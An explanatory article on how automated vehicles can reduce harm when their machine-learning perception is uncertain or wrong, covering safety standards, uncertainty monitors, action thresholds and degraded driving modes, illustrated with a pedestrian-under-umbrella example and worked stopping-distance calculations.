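# Reducing harm in operation when a vehicle's machine-learning component is uncertain or wrong

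## What does it mean to reduce the severity of a hazard caused by a machine-learning component?

Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems use machine learning to find the road, other vehicles and people in data from cameras, radars and laser scanners. Engineers train the model on a large set of labelled images, using an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished model then labels images from outside that set, getting most right and some wrong. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), perception built this way will never be perfect, and the rest of the system has to allow for that. This includes planning what to do when the model is uncertain or mistaken, such as slowing down, braking, stopping somewhere or calling a human. Engineers call these steps operation-time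 measures because they act while the vehicle is in use, not during development.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a town street at 50 km/h, at dusk, in light rain. A person under a large umbrella is standing between two parked vans. The camera model assigns the shape a probability of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "street furniture". Nobody is in danger yet, and perhaps nobody will be. Whether anyone is injured depends on several further steps, and it is possible to intervene at each of them.

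### From a gap in the data to an injury

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the first part of the sequence. It starts with a cause, such as a training set with very few people under umbrellas. This causes an insufficiency in the model, which recognises people poorly when their heads and shoulders are out of view. The insufficiency may have no effect for thousands of kilometres, until an input exposes it. Burton calls this a triggering condition, which here is a particular umbrella in a particular light. The model then wrongly labels the person "street furniture". A post-processing step could still compensate for the error, for instance by comparing the camera's output with the radar's or by rejecting objects that move implausibly from one image to the next. The machine-learning system as a whole takes an unsafe action only if that step also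 fails. In this case, it reports a clear path and the car holds its speed.

Burton adapted the scheme from an older model of computer dependability, in which faults lead to errors and errors to failures, and wrote it for machine-learning models trained in advance on labelled data. Missing examples are one of several problems that can start this sequence. The National Academies add that learning methods favour common cases over rare ones, that human labellers make mistakes, and that models pick up accidental cues, such as the snow in the background that one system used to tell bears from dogs.

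Burton's chain ends at the unsafe action. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), extends it to the injury. Hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. Harm follows only if the scene also contains the conditions for it and nobody controls the event in time. For example, the same wrong label hurts no one if the person under the umbrella stays on the pavement, and even if they step into the road, someone may brake or they may jump clear.

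Why not simply remove the errors at the source? Burton writes the ideal as a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies a set of assumptions *A* about the road and the vehicle, the output of the machine-learning system *M* must satisfy a set of guarantees *G*:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

One such guarantee might be that, in any sequence of *N* images, the system detects each pedestrian within a critical range well enough to avoid a collision. Engineers cannot check this for every possible image, so they treat it as a probability and require the guarantee to hold for at least a stated share of inputs. That share can only be estimated, because it depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads, which no one knows exactly. Whatever the share, some errors will still occur on the road.

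Burton sorts the measures for handling this remainder during operation into four types. Engineers can extend the model so that it reports its own uncertainty, test its outputs for plausibility, repeat the task with another algorithm or sensor, or change something outside the machine-learning system, such as the vehicle's speed in certain weather. The first three are meant to catch the error, while a lower speed changes its consequences without correcting it.

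That difference matters more than it may seem to. In Burton's worked analysis of a pedestrian detector, comparison with other sensors is the remedy in operation for people the model has missed through poor generalisation, but the column for operation-time measures is empty for objects it has put in the wrong class. Burton also warns that for some kinds of error, missed objects among them, no effective operation-time measure may exist. A model that is confidently wrong raises no alarm, so a response that waits for an alarm never starts. A car that already drives more slowly in the rain has some protection anyway. (How uncertain an output must be before the vehicle reacts is a separate problem.)

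### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour" (quoted in Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). Harm means injury or damage to people's health. A hazard therefore lies in the vehicle's behaviour, not the model's output. If the camera labels a pedestrian as street furniture, that is an error, and the hazard is that the car fails to brake. In the standard, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

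Engineers who follow the standard rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the full scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, through S1, light and moderate injuries, and S2, severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, to S3, life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain. Exposure runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control, so a higher number means that people have less control.

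Exposure, according to the consultancy Kugler Maag, measures how often a vehicle is in a situation where a fault would matter, not how often the fault occurs. For headlights that fail at night, exposure is the share of driving time spent in the dark. Controllability concerns whether anyone in danger, including pedestrians as well as the driver, could still avoid injury by reacting in time.

The three ratings together give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, which sets how rigorously the part must be developed. Using the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary quality control is enough. A driverless car that fails to brake for someone on a busy street might rate S3,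 E4 and C3, for a total of ten. Reducing the likely injury to S2, or giving people enough of a chance to react for a C2 rating, would each lower the total to nine.

Nobody computes an ASIL while the car is moving, and the classes are too coarse to steer by. A rough product is more useful for thinking about a single moment on the road:

expected harm ≈ P(unsafe action) × P(someone is in the way) × P(nobody averts it) × severity

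Each probability is conditional on the events before it. Strictly speaking, "reducing the severity of a hazard" means reducing only the last term, which is how badly the accident would hurt people if it happened. Many of the measures that engineers discuss under that heading act on the other terms, and a few act on all of them.

### When nothing has broken

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The standard would apply if the car in the example had missed the pedestrian because a memory chip failed. On a plain reading, it would not apply if the hardware and code worked as built but the model returned "street furniture" because of gaps in its training set. When NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, applied ISO 26262 to automated lane centring, it accordingly left perception failures out of the study unless faulty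 electronics had caused them.

Salay and colleagues traced the misfit to the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and then check the component against that specification. A training set is always incomplete, so it cannot serve as a full specification. For some tasks, a full specification may not exist. People recognise pedestrians without being able to write down the rule they use, and they can offer only partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall.

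These cases are the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition triggers it. In the introduction, ISO names machine learning as a technology for which such causes are particularly relevant. ISO also replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition of a hazard, so a system that is not malfunctioning can now be the source of one. One of the standard's examples is the reverse of the umbrella case. An emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Engineers call a safety response to a nonexistent danger a false activation.

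The older ratings can hide such problems. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examined a hands-free driving feature that switches on by mistake on a road resembling a motorway. Under ISO 26262 they rated the event S2, E2 and C2, a total of six and therefore QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448 the same S2 and C2 ratings require a further assessment of the remaining risk, because both are above zero. They argue that a driver who has just been offered hands-free driving may not know the offer was a mistake, and the argument seems sound.

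Neither standard goes far into how to build and check a learned model. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), partly fills this gap and supplements the other two standards. It covers AI elements in the vehicle and the ways their outputs fall short, with a focus on machine learning. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a camera that reads stop signs. Hawkins uses the vehicle's braking distance and the number of images it needs for a decision to derive a requirement that the component detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. Another requirement limits false detections, because a car that stops for a sign that isn't there could be hit from behind.

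Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 must report where in the range of possible inputs the model falls short of such figures, so that the designers of the surrounding vehicle can compensate. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the vehicle must alert the driver and begin a controlled deceleration within 100 milliseconds if the system's confidence that the car is on a permitted road drops below 0.80. They offer this as a proof of concept, and the threshold is an untested example. Both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are already due for revision.

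### What slowing down changes

Some measures make an accident less likely, some make it less harmful, and some make it easier for people to avert. The examples of misuse in ISO 21448 show that severity and controllability can worsen independently. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt makes a possible crash more severe but doesn't affect the driving. A driver who falls asleep while using a driver-assistance system makes its errors harder to control without causing them.

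Slowing down improves all three, starting with likelihood. In an example from the National Academies, a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, because the object may become recognisable on the way. A slower approach also yields more images. A car covers the 80 metres in Hawkins's requirement in 5.8 seconds at 50 km/h and in 9.6 seconds at 30 km/h, so the same camera takes two-thirds more images. The extra images help against scattered errors, which later images can correct, but much less against a blind spot, where the model gets every image wrong for the same reason. Burton makes a similar distinction between sporadic errors, which post-processing can filter out, and consecutive errors, which are harder to detect.

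The effect on severity is a matter of physics. Let the person under the umbrella step out 15 metres ahead of the car. Allow half a second before the brakes bite, and then a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road and an optimistic one for a wet street. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

From 30 km/h, the car stops in 8.5 metres, more than six metres short of the person. From 50 km/h, it needs 19 metres and hits the person at about 29 km/h, close to the slower car's speed before braking. If the model fails to detect the person and neither car brakes, the slower car hits with only 36% of the faster car's kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed. The exact point at which the injury moves from S3 to S2 can't be calculated from these figures, because it depends on the victim's age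 and how the car strikes.

Lower speed improves controllability because it gives the pedestrian more time to step back, a driver more time to look up and brake, and the car behind more time to respond. Burton mentions reduced speed only briefly, as a measure that could make certain errors both less frequent and less severe, and gives no figures. But a car that slows for every odd shape is unpredictable, and Hawkins notes that unpredictable behaviour by one vehicle can provoke sudden overtaking by others.

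Few other responses have such a broad effect. Braking in the last second before an unavoidable impact reduces severity but does little else. A warning to the driver does not change the model or the car's speed, and it works only if the driver responds. It is therefore worth identifying which of the three effects each action has, because a measure that depends on a human reaction cannot work in a vehicle with no human in it.

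### Who is there to act

Who can respond depends on the level of automation. The industry uses six levels, defined by the engineering society SAE and adopted by ISO. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the system shares steering and speed control with the driver. At Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must always watch the road and step in when needed. Levels 1 and 2 are classed as driver assistance. From Level 3 up, the system also watches the road and is called an automated driving system. Level 3 still requires a person who is ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system must handle problems without human help, and at Level 5 it must do so everywhere.

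Only Level 5 systems are designed to drive everywhere. Levels 1 to 4 work within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One system's domain might be motorways in daylight and good weather. A response is needed when the vehicle leaves its domain, but the exit can be difficult to detect. The National Academies point out that a detector for fog or rain may itself rely on machine learning and make mistakes. The model may also fail inside the domain. For example, the domain may include town streets at dusk, but the model can still get the umbrella wrong there.

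The same wrong label thus leads to different situations at different levels of automation. In a Level 2 car, the driver ought to be watching the person between the vans already and can brake without waiting for a signal. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may be reading, and needs a request to take over and some seconds to respond. A Level 4 car may be empty, and its system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a stable and usually stationary state that ends a trip the vehicle cannot safely continue. A company that runs a fleet of such cars can also have staff advise a single vehicle remotely, or withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road.

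The table lists the main responses from mildest to most drastic. The order is approximate because a full stop, for example, is much more serious in the middle lane of a motorway than in a car park.

| Response | Who acts | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down, leave more room and gather more images | Vehicle | Likelihood, severity and the chance to avert |
| Continue in a degraded mode, with fewer functions or a lower top speed | Vehicle | Likelihood; also severity if speed falls |
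| Get advice or confirmation from a person elsewhere while the vehicle still drives (remote assistance) | Remote assistant | Likelihood |
| Ask the person in the driver's seat to resume driving (takeover request) | Driver | The chance to avert |
| Hand control from the learned component to a simpler one | Vehicle | Likelihood |
| Brake hard | Vehicle | Likelihood if the car stops in time, severity if it does not |
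| End the trip in a minimal risk condition | Vehicle | Likelihood and severity, though a stationary car can be a new hazard |
| Withdraw the fleet from a kind of road or weather | Fleet operator | Likelihood, by cutting exposure |

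## When is an uncertain output reason enough to act?

Most of the responses in the table above need a trigger. Engineers must decide in advance what the vehicle will treat as a sign that its model may be wrong, and how strong that sign must be before the vehicle slows, brakes or calls someone. The threshold is fairly easy to set because it depends largely on how bad a needless response would be. It is harder to decide which signs to use, because some of the most dangerous errors don't produce any.

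### Five signs that a model may be wrong

The most obvious sign is the model's own confidence, like the 0.5 for "pedestrian" in the umbrella case. This score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of all detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers often rescale the scores after training, using images they held back. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual methods apply the same correction to every input and therefore fail when conditions change, for example in heavy rain or snow. Their method varies the correction according to how closely a detected object resembles correctly detected objects from training, and it beat the standard methods in both familiar and altered conditions. But even a perfectly calibrated score can't reveal a pedestrian the model has missed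 altogether, because only detected objects receive scores.

Disagreement among models is another sign of uncertainty. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, trained four networks of the same design from different random starting points to find cars in lidar (laser scanner) data. One of their two uncertainty measures rises as the four boxes around a car overlap less, and the other rises as the average confidence falls. Networks tend to disagree where the training data doesn't settle the answer, but they agree on a wrong answer if the data led all of them to it. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, note that no voting rule can correct an error that every model makes.

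A vehicle can also check how far its inputs lie from the training data. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024), from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes one such method, SafeML. During development, engineers store the statistical distribution of the training data. In operation, the system computes the same statistics for incoming images and measures how far their distribution is from the stored one. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the system can discard the model's output or start a prepared response.

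However, a component can be wrong even when its input is familiar. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested monitors on everyday photographs, where their person detector found 64.3% of the people. When they used three standard novelty detectors to reject suspicious images, the share found in the remaining images rose only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, because the person detector was missing people in ordinary pictures. A monitor trained directly on examples of those misses raised the share to 84.5%, but in rain, snow and fog it raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

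Cameras, radars and lidars have different physical weaknesses, so a contradiction between them suggests that at least one is wrong. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system. In its introductory example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Their estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, so even the sensor with no misses has a rate above zero. Assuming the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 91,000.

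Comparing two sensors does not expose every error, because both can miss the same object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over nuScenes, a public collection of short driving recordings. Both detectors found 28.4% of the pedestrians, only one of them found 34.5%, and neither found 37.1%, so for that last group there was no contradiction to detect. Distance explains much of this, and within 10 metres the two detectors jointly missed only 5.2% of objects of all kinds. That is still more than the 2.9% or so expected if their failures were independent, given that the camera detector missed 18.7% at that range and the lidar detector 15.6%. A contradiction also does not always reveal which sensor is at fault, as *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*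 (2026) notes.

Finally, the system can check for implausible changes over time. If an object disappears for a tenth of a second or jumps three metres sideways, the cause is probably a perception error. Like the extra images from a slower approach, this check helps with scattered errors but not with a blind spot. For example, it won't reveal that a person waiting at the kerb is consistently mistaken for street furniture, because neither moves much.

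### How well the monitors do on driving data

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compared several of these signs on the same task. The study ran a lidar detector on 150 nuScenes scenes held out of training and marked a frame as bad if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. About 15% of frames were bad. Each monitor then had to distinguish bad frames from good ones without access to the right answers. The middle column below gives the probability that a monitor ranks a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of good frames that set off an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones.

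| Sign | Ranking score | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from training data | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, single frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The detector's confidence was worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because such frames tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains something else that the detector detects with high confidence. The trained monitors, which use the detector's internal activity, did better, and using four frames instead of one helped a little. But a monitor that flags three-quarters of good frames can't be used to trigger the brakes. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it only alongside other evidence.

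A monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) performed better, flagging 29 of 31 silent failures and raising no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. With only 100 scenarios, however, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, or about one in 28 scenarios. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports that a monitor detected contradictions between differently built perception models, but the evaluation was qualitative and did not yet include the automatic switch to a fallback.

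An uncertainty threshold that works in one kind of weather may fail in another. Patel and Jung chose a threshold on clear-weather data and discarded every detection with a higher uncertainty. On average, 9% of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong in clear weather, and 17% were wrong in rain. The ranking score was slightly better in rain, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. Stricter thresholds that stayed within a 1% error limit after conditions changed kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and each correct detection discarded is a real car missing from the planner's input.

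Even these results are less certain than they appear, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and so provide little independent evidence. To show that a 1% limit holds, Patel and Jung need roughly 300 independent recordings to select a threshold and more to test it, even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150. When they counted recordings instead of frames, they could not determine whether any threshold met the limit.

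In the umbrella case, all five signs could fail at once. Suppose the model labels the pedestrian "street furniture" with a confidence of 0.97. Other networks with the same gap in their training data agree, a wet street at dusk looks familiar enough, the lidar returns an upright shape that could be a post or a person, and the label never changes. No usable threshold on these signs will catch such a confident error, so the vehicle needs an estimate of the model's failure rate that does not depend on the model's behavior at that moment.

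### The uncertainty wrapper

Fraunhofer IESE has developed an "uncertainty wrapper", which leaves the machine-learning model unchanged and adds a separate estimate of the chance that its output is wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) describe the wrapper's two parts in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. A quality impact model covers conditions that make the task harder, such as darkness or a blurred image. A scope compliance model checks whether the vehicle is still in the setting for which engineers tested the machine-learning model, for instance by comparing its GPS position with the permitted area.

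For the first part, a decision tree sorts the test images into groups with similar conditions, and engineers count the model's errors in each. Suppose the group "dusk, light rain" contains 300 images and the model got them all right. At 95% confidence, its true error rate in such conditions could still be as high as about 1%, and the wrapper reports this upper limit. With three errors, the limit would be about 2.6%. On the road, the wrapper measures the current conditions, finds the matching group and looks up its limit. It then adds the uncertainty about scope, which is the chance that the car has left the tested area. If the limit is 1% and that chance is 2%, the combined uncertainty is about 3%.

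The scope part can also use an input's distance from the training data. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024), the developers degraded images of German traffic signs with effects such as blur and fog, measured how far each batch of 50 lay from the training data, and recorded how many signs the model got wrong. A curve through these points converts any new distance into an expected error. Ten batches of ordinary signs scored between 0 and 0.11, and ten of photographed house numbers, which are outside the model's scope, scored between 0.88 and 1. At 10 images a second, a batch of 50 takes five seconds to fill, so the method is fast enough to detect that a car has driven into fog but much too slow to help it react to a pedestrian.

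The wrapper partly protects against confident errors. Its uncertainty estimate stays high at dusk in the rain even when the model's own confidence is high. But the estimate applies to similar images as a group, so it may correctly put the failure rate in such conditions at up to 1 in 40 without indicating that the model is wrong about a particular image.

### Turning an estimate into a different action

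Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, take the next step and ask what the rest of the vehicle should do with such a number. Their example is a truck following another at a safe distance. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, the follower must still be able to stop behind it:

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / 2b_F − v_L² / 2b_L

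Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b_F and b_L are the decelerations of the two trucks. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. The leader's deceleration depends on the grip of its tyres, which a learned model estimates. An error is dangerous only if the model underestimates the grip, because the leader can then stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects. Without a learned model, engineers would always assume the highest conceivable grip, a friction coefficient of 1.1, and accept a long gap.

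The simplest of the four patterns is the uncertainty supervisor. It receives the estimate and the chance that it is too low. If that chance is above a fixed limit, the supervisor discards the estimate and passes on the worst-case value of 1.1. The safety margin selector instead receives the whole range of possible values with their uncertainties, and picks one high enough that its chance of being too low is within the limit. If the model's estimate is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the limit is one in a million, the selector passes on 0.74. At 80 km/h, this allows a gap about 11 metres shorter than the worst-case value does. Both patterns also have an adaptive version, in which the limit depends on the situation. The simulation assumed a limit of one in 100,000 while a driver supervises and one in a million otherwise.

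| Pattern | Average safe gap at a reaction time of 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| Worst case always | 14.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m |

The best pattern shortens the gap by 29%, or by 13% with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, which is closer to a human's. These gains come from a simulation with assumed weather and model errors, and they disappear when the model is imprecise and the limit is strict. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat errors that persist from one moment to the next. But the patterns are easy to apply to other tasks. In the umbrella example, a supervisor would replace "street furniture" with the worst case, "pedestrian", and the planner would slow down as it does for anyone standing at the kerb.

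### Where to set the threshold

The patterns need a limit, and the limit should follow from the consequences. Let p be the chance that the output is dangerously wrong. If it is, the expected harm is H₀ when the vehicle does nothing and H₁ when it acts. If the output was good enough after all, acting causes a harm C, such as a collision from behind. Doing nothing then costs pH₀ on average, while acting costs pH₁ + (1 − p)C. Acting is better when

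pH₀ > pH₁ + (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H₀ − H₁)

If H₀ is 1 and the action removes four-fifths of the harm, H₁ is 0.2. When the penalty for acting needlessly is 0.01, the threshold is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. When the penalty is 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. A vehicle therefore has good reason to slow down at a level of doubt that would not justify an emergency stop.

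This holds even if the mild response is much less effective. Give gentle slowing an H₁ of 0.6 and a C of 0.001, and its threshold is 0.25%. Give hard braking an H₁ of 0.2 and a C of 0.1. It beats doing nothing above 11%, but it beats gentle slowing only above about 20%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has good values for C on real roads, but they explain why mild responses should usually come first and drastic ones only as the evidence hardens. (A cost that looks negligible for one car can still matter in the total harm across a fleet.)

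In the formula, p is the chance that the output is dangerously wrong. It is easily confused with the chance that the output is wrong at all, which is usually far larger. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a car that mistakes an animal crossing the road for a pedestrian and stops, which is an error but need not be a hazard. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, scored missed objects by the braking or steering they would require, and phantom objects by the speed a car would lose in reacting to them. In two driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

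In the umbrella case, suppose the shape has a 50% chance of being a person, and one such person in 50 steps out in front of the car. Then p is 1%, which is high enough to justify slowing gently but far too low to justify braking hard.

The threshold also depends on the situation. A collision does more harm at higher speed, and if both H₀ and H₁ double, the threshold falls by almost half. A truck close behind raises C, which raises the threshold. The adaptive patterns are a rough version of the same reasoning. If p comes from an uncertainty wrapper, it is an upper limit, so the vehicle will act somewhat more often than the formula requires.

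### False alarms and the cost of waiting

A vehicle decides many times a second whether an output is uncertain enough to act on, so even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms. If a camera delivers 10 frames a second and a monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 frames, the vehicle gets a false alarm every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour.

Dangerous errors are also rare, so even a good monitor's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains a dangerous error and the monitor catches 95% of them. In 100,000 frames, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, just under one true alarm. The chance of a dangerous error after an alarm is then only about 0.9%. This is below even the 1.2% threshold, although the monitor is far better than any in the nuScenes comparison.

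The usual remedy, persistence, is to act only if the alarm lasts for several frames. False alarms in successive frames are not independent, because the same odd reflection is still there a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. If each instead has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 36 false frames an hour arrive in about 18 bursts, and a quarter of these last for three frames or more. The car would still react needlessly four or five times an hour. A system can also combine the frames before it judges them. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) did this for traffic signs and improved both the model's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

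The system in *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) blocks a planned manoeuvre that conflicts with what other road users seem to intend. The first version counted "uncertain" as half a conflict, and it triggered nine times in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving. In the second version, an uncertain judgement could raise an advisory but could not block a manoeuvre by itself. False triggers fell from 1.54 to 0.341 a minute, and the system still repaired the plan in its main crash replay. The study used only five crash clips, and 0.341 a minute is still about 20 false triggers an hour.

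Xu and Sankar also smooth the conflict score with a running average, giving each new value a weight of 30% and the previous average 70%. In the second version, the warning switches on at 0.35 and off only below 0.25, so that it does not flicker. Smoothing adds a delay, as counting frames does. If the average starts at zero and the raw score jumps to 0.5 and stays there, the average takes four cycles of a tenth of a second each to pass 0.35.

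Such delays can be dangerous. Waiting for two more frames after the first alarm takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. In the earlier example of a person stepping out 15 metres ahead, the car then hits them at about 37 km/h instead of 29, with about 70% more energy. A deliberate delay to suppress false alarms also played a part in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018. It therefore makes sense to slow gently at the first doubtful frame but brake hard only if the alarm persists. If the car is already down to 30 km/h when the person steps out, it travels 1.7 metres during the same wait and still stops almost five metres short of them.

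## How can the vehicle keep driving when it trusts its model less?

A car that slows gently at the first frame its model is unsure about is already in a degraded mode, in which it continues the trip at a lower speed, with fewer functions or in a narrower range of conditions. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) distinguishes fail-degraded systems, which keep working after a fault with reduced performance, from fail-safe systems, which can then only bring the vehicle to a safe state. The taxonomy covers faults, and a model can be uncertain without having a fault, but a vehicle can use the same modes in both cases.

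Continuing to drive demands more of a vehicle than stopping does. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that a vehicle that must keep driving after a failure may need different hardware from one that only has to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some designs offer few ways to continue. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), three of the four degraded modes are kinds of stop. But many periods of uncertainty are brief, such as those caused by a patch of fog or an odd shape at the kerb, and stopping has its own risks, so it is worth working out how far a car can safely continue.

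### What a lower speed buys

Suppose the perception system confirms an obstacle only when it is 18 metres away. The system needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With initial speed *v*, distance *D*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the impact speed follows from

v_impact² = v² − 2a(D − vt)

and the car stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or less. From 60 km/h, the car covers 8.3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 9.7 metres for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. From 50 km/h it hits at about 22 km/h. From 40 km/h it stops with 3.6 metres to spare.

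If the obstacle is a person, an injury-risk curve translates these speeds into harm. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of pedestrian crashes and put the risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. A logistic curve that runs close to these points is

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.104(v − 59)))

with *v* in km/h. The last column of the table applies the same curve to a car whose model never detects the person, so that it hits at full speed.

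| Speed before braking | Impact speed | Risk of death | Risk of death if the car never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 43 km/h | 16% | 53% |
| 50 km/h | 22 km/h | 2% | 28% |
| 40 km/h | none | 0% | 12% |

Driving at 50 km/h instead of 60 lowers the impact speed by 21 km/h, because the slower car covers less ground before the brakes act and because braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount of *v²*, not of *v*. The benefit is smaller but still large when the car doesn't brake at all, and it doesn't depend on any monitor. These are averages over victims of all ages, and older people die at lower speeds. The curve also covers only deaths, and a person struck at 22 km/h can still be badly hurt.

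The same arithmetic, used in reverse, gives a speed limit for the degraded mode. A car that can confirm obstacles at 18 metres can stop in time from at most 46 km/h. The distance at which the system perceives things limits its safe speed, a requirement Czarnecki calls "assured clear distance ahead" in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. One sample specification there requires pedestrian detection within 10 metres, a delay of at most 0.5 seconds and a position error of at most half a metre. With the same brakes, that would allow a speed of about 31 km/h. The relevant distance is the one at which this vehicle's perception is currently reliable, which may differ considerably from how far a person could see.

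It is easy to leave the delay out. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor for adaptive cruise control that computes a maximum speed for each distance:

V_safe = √(V_f² + 2K(d − S_d))

This is the standard braking equation if V_f is the speed to which the car must slow, K its deceleration, d the distance ahead and S_d a distance held in reserve. For a stationary obstacle at 18 metres and no reserve, the equation gives a maximum speed of 57 km/h. If the car starts braking half a second late at that speed, it would hit the obstacle at 38 km/h. The reserve therefore has to cover the distance the car travels before it brakes, which increases with speed.

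### What else the vehicle can give up

The vehicle can also increase its following distance when it trusts its model less. If the planner waits for three more frames, at 10 frames a second, before it accepts the camera's output, it reacts 0.3 seconds later. At 80 km/h, the car then needs another 6.7 metres behind the vehicle in front.

Some manoeuvres require the car to see farther than driving straight on does, so it makes sense to drop them first. In an unprotected turn, for example, the car crosses oncoming traffic with no signal to hold that traffic back. If the turn takes five seconds and oncoming cars drive at 50 km/h, the system has to rule out any car within 69 metres. If heavy rain cuts reliable detection to 60 metres, the turn is no longer safe, but a car going straight on at 50 km/h can still stop in less than 30 metres, even on a wet road. The planner can instead pick a route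 where signals hold back oncoming traffic during turns.

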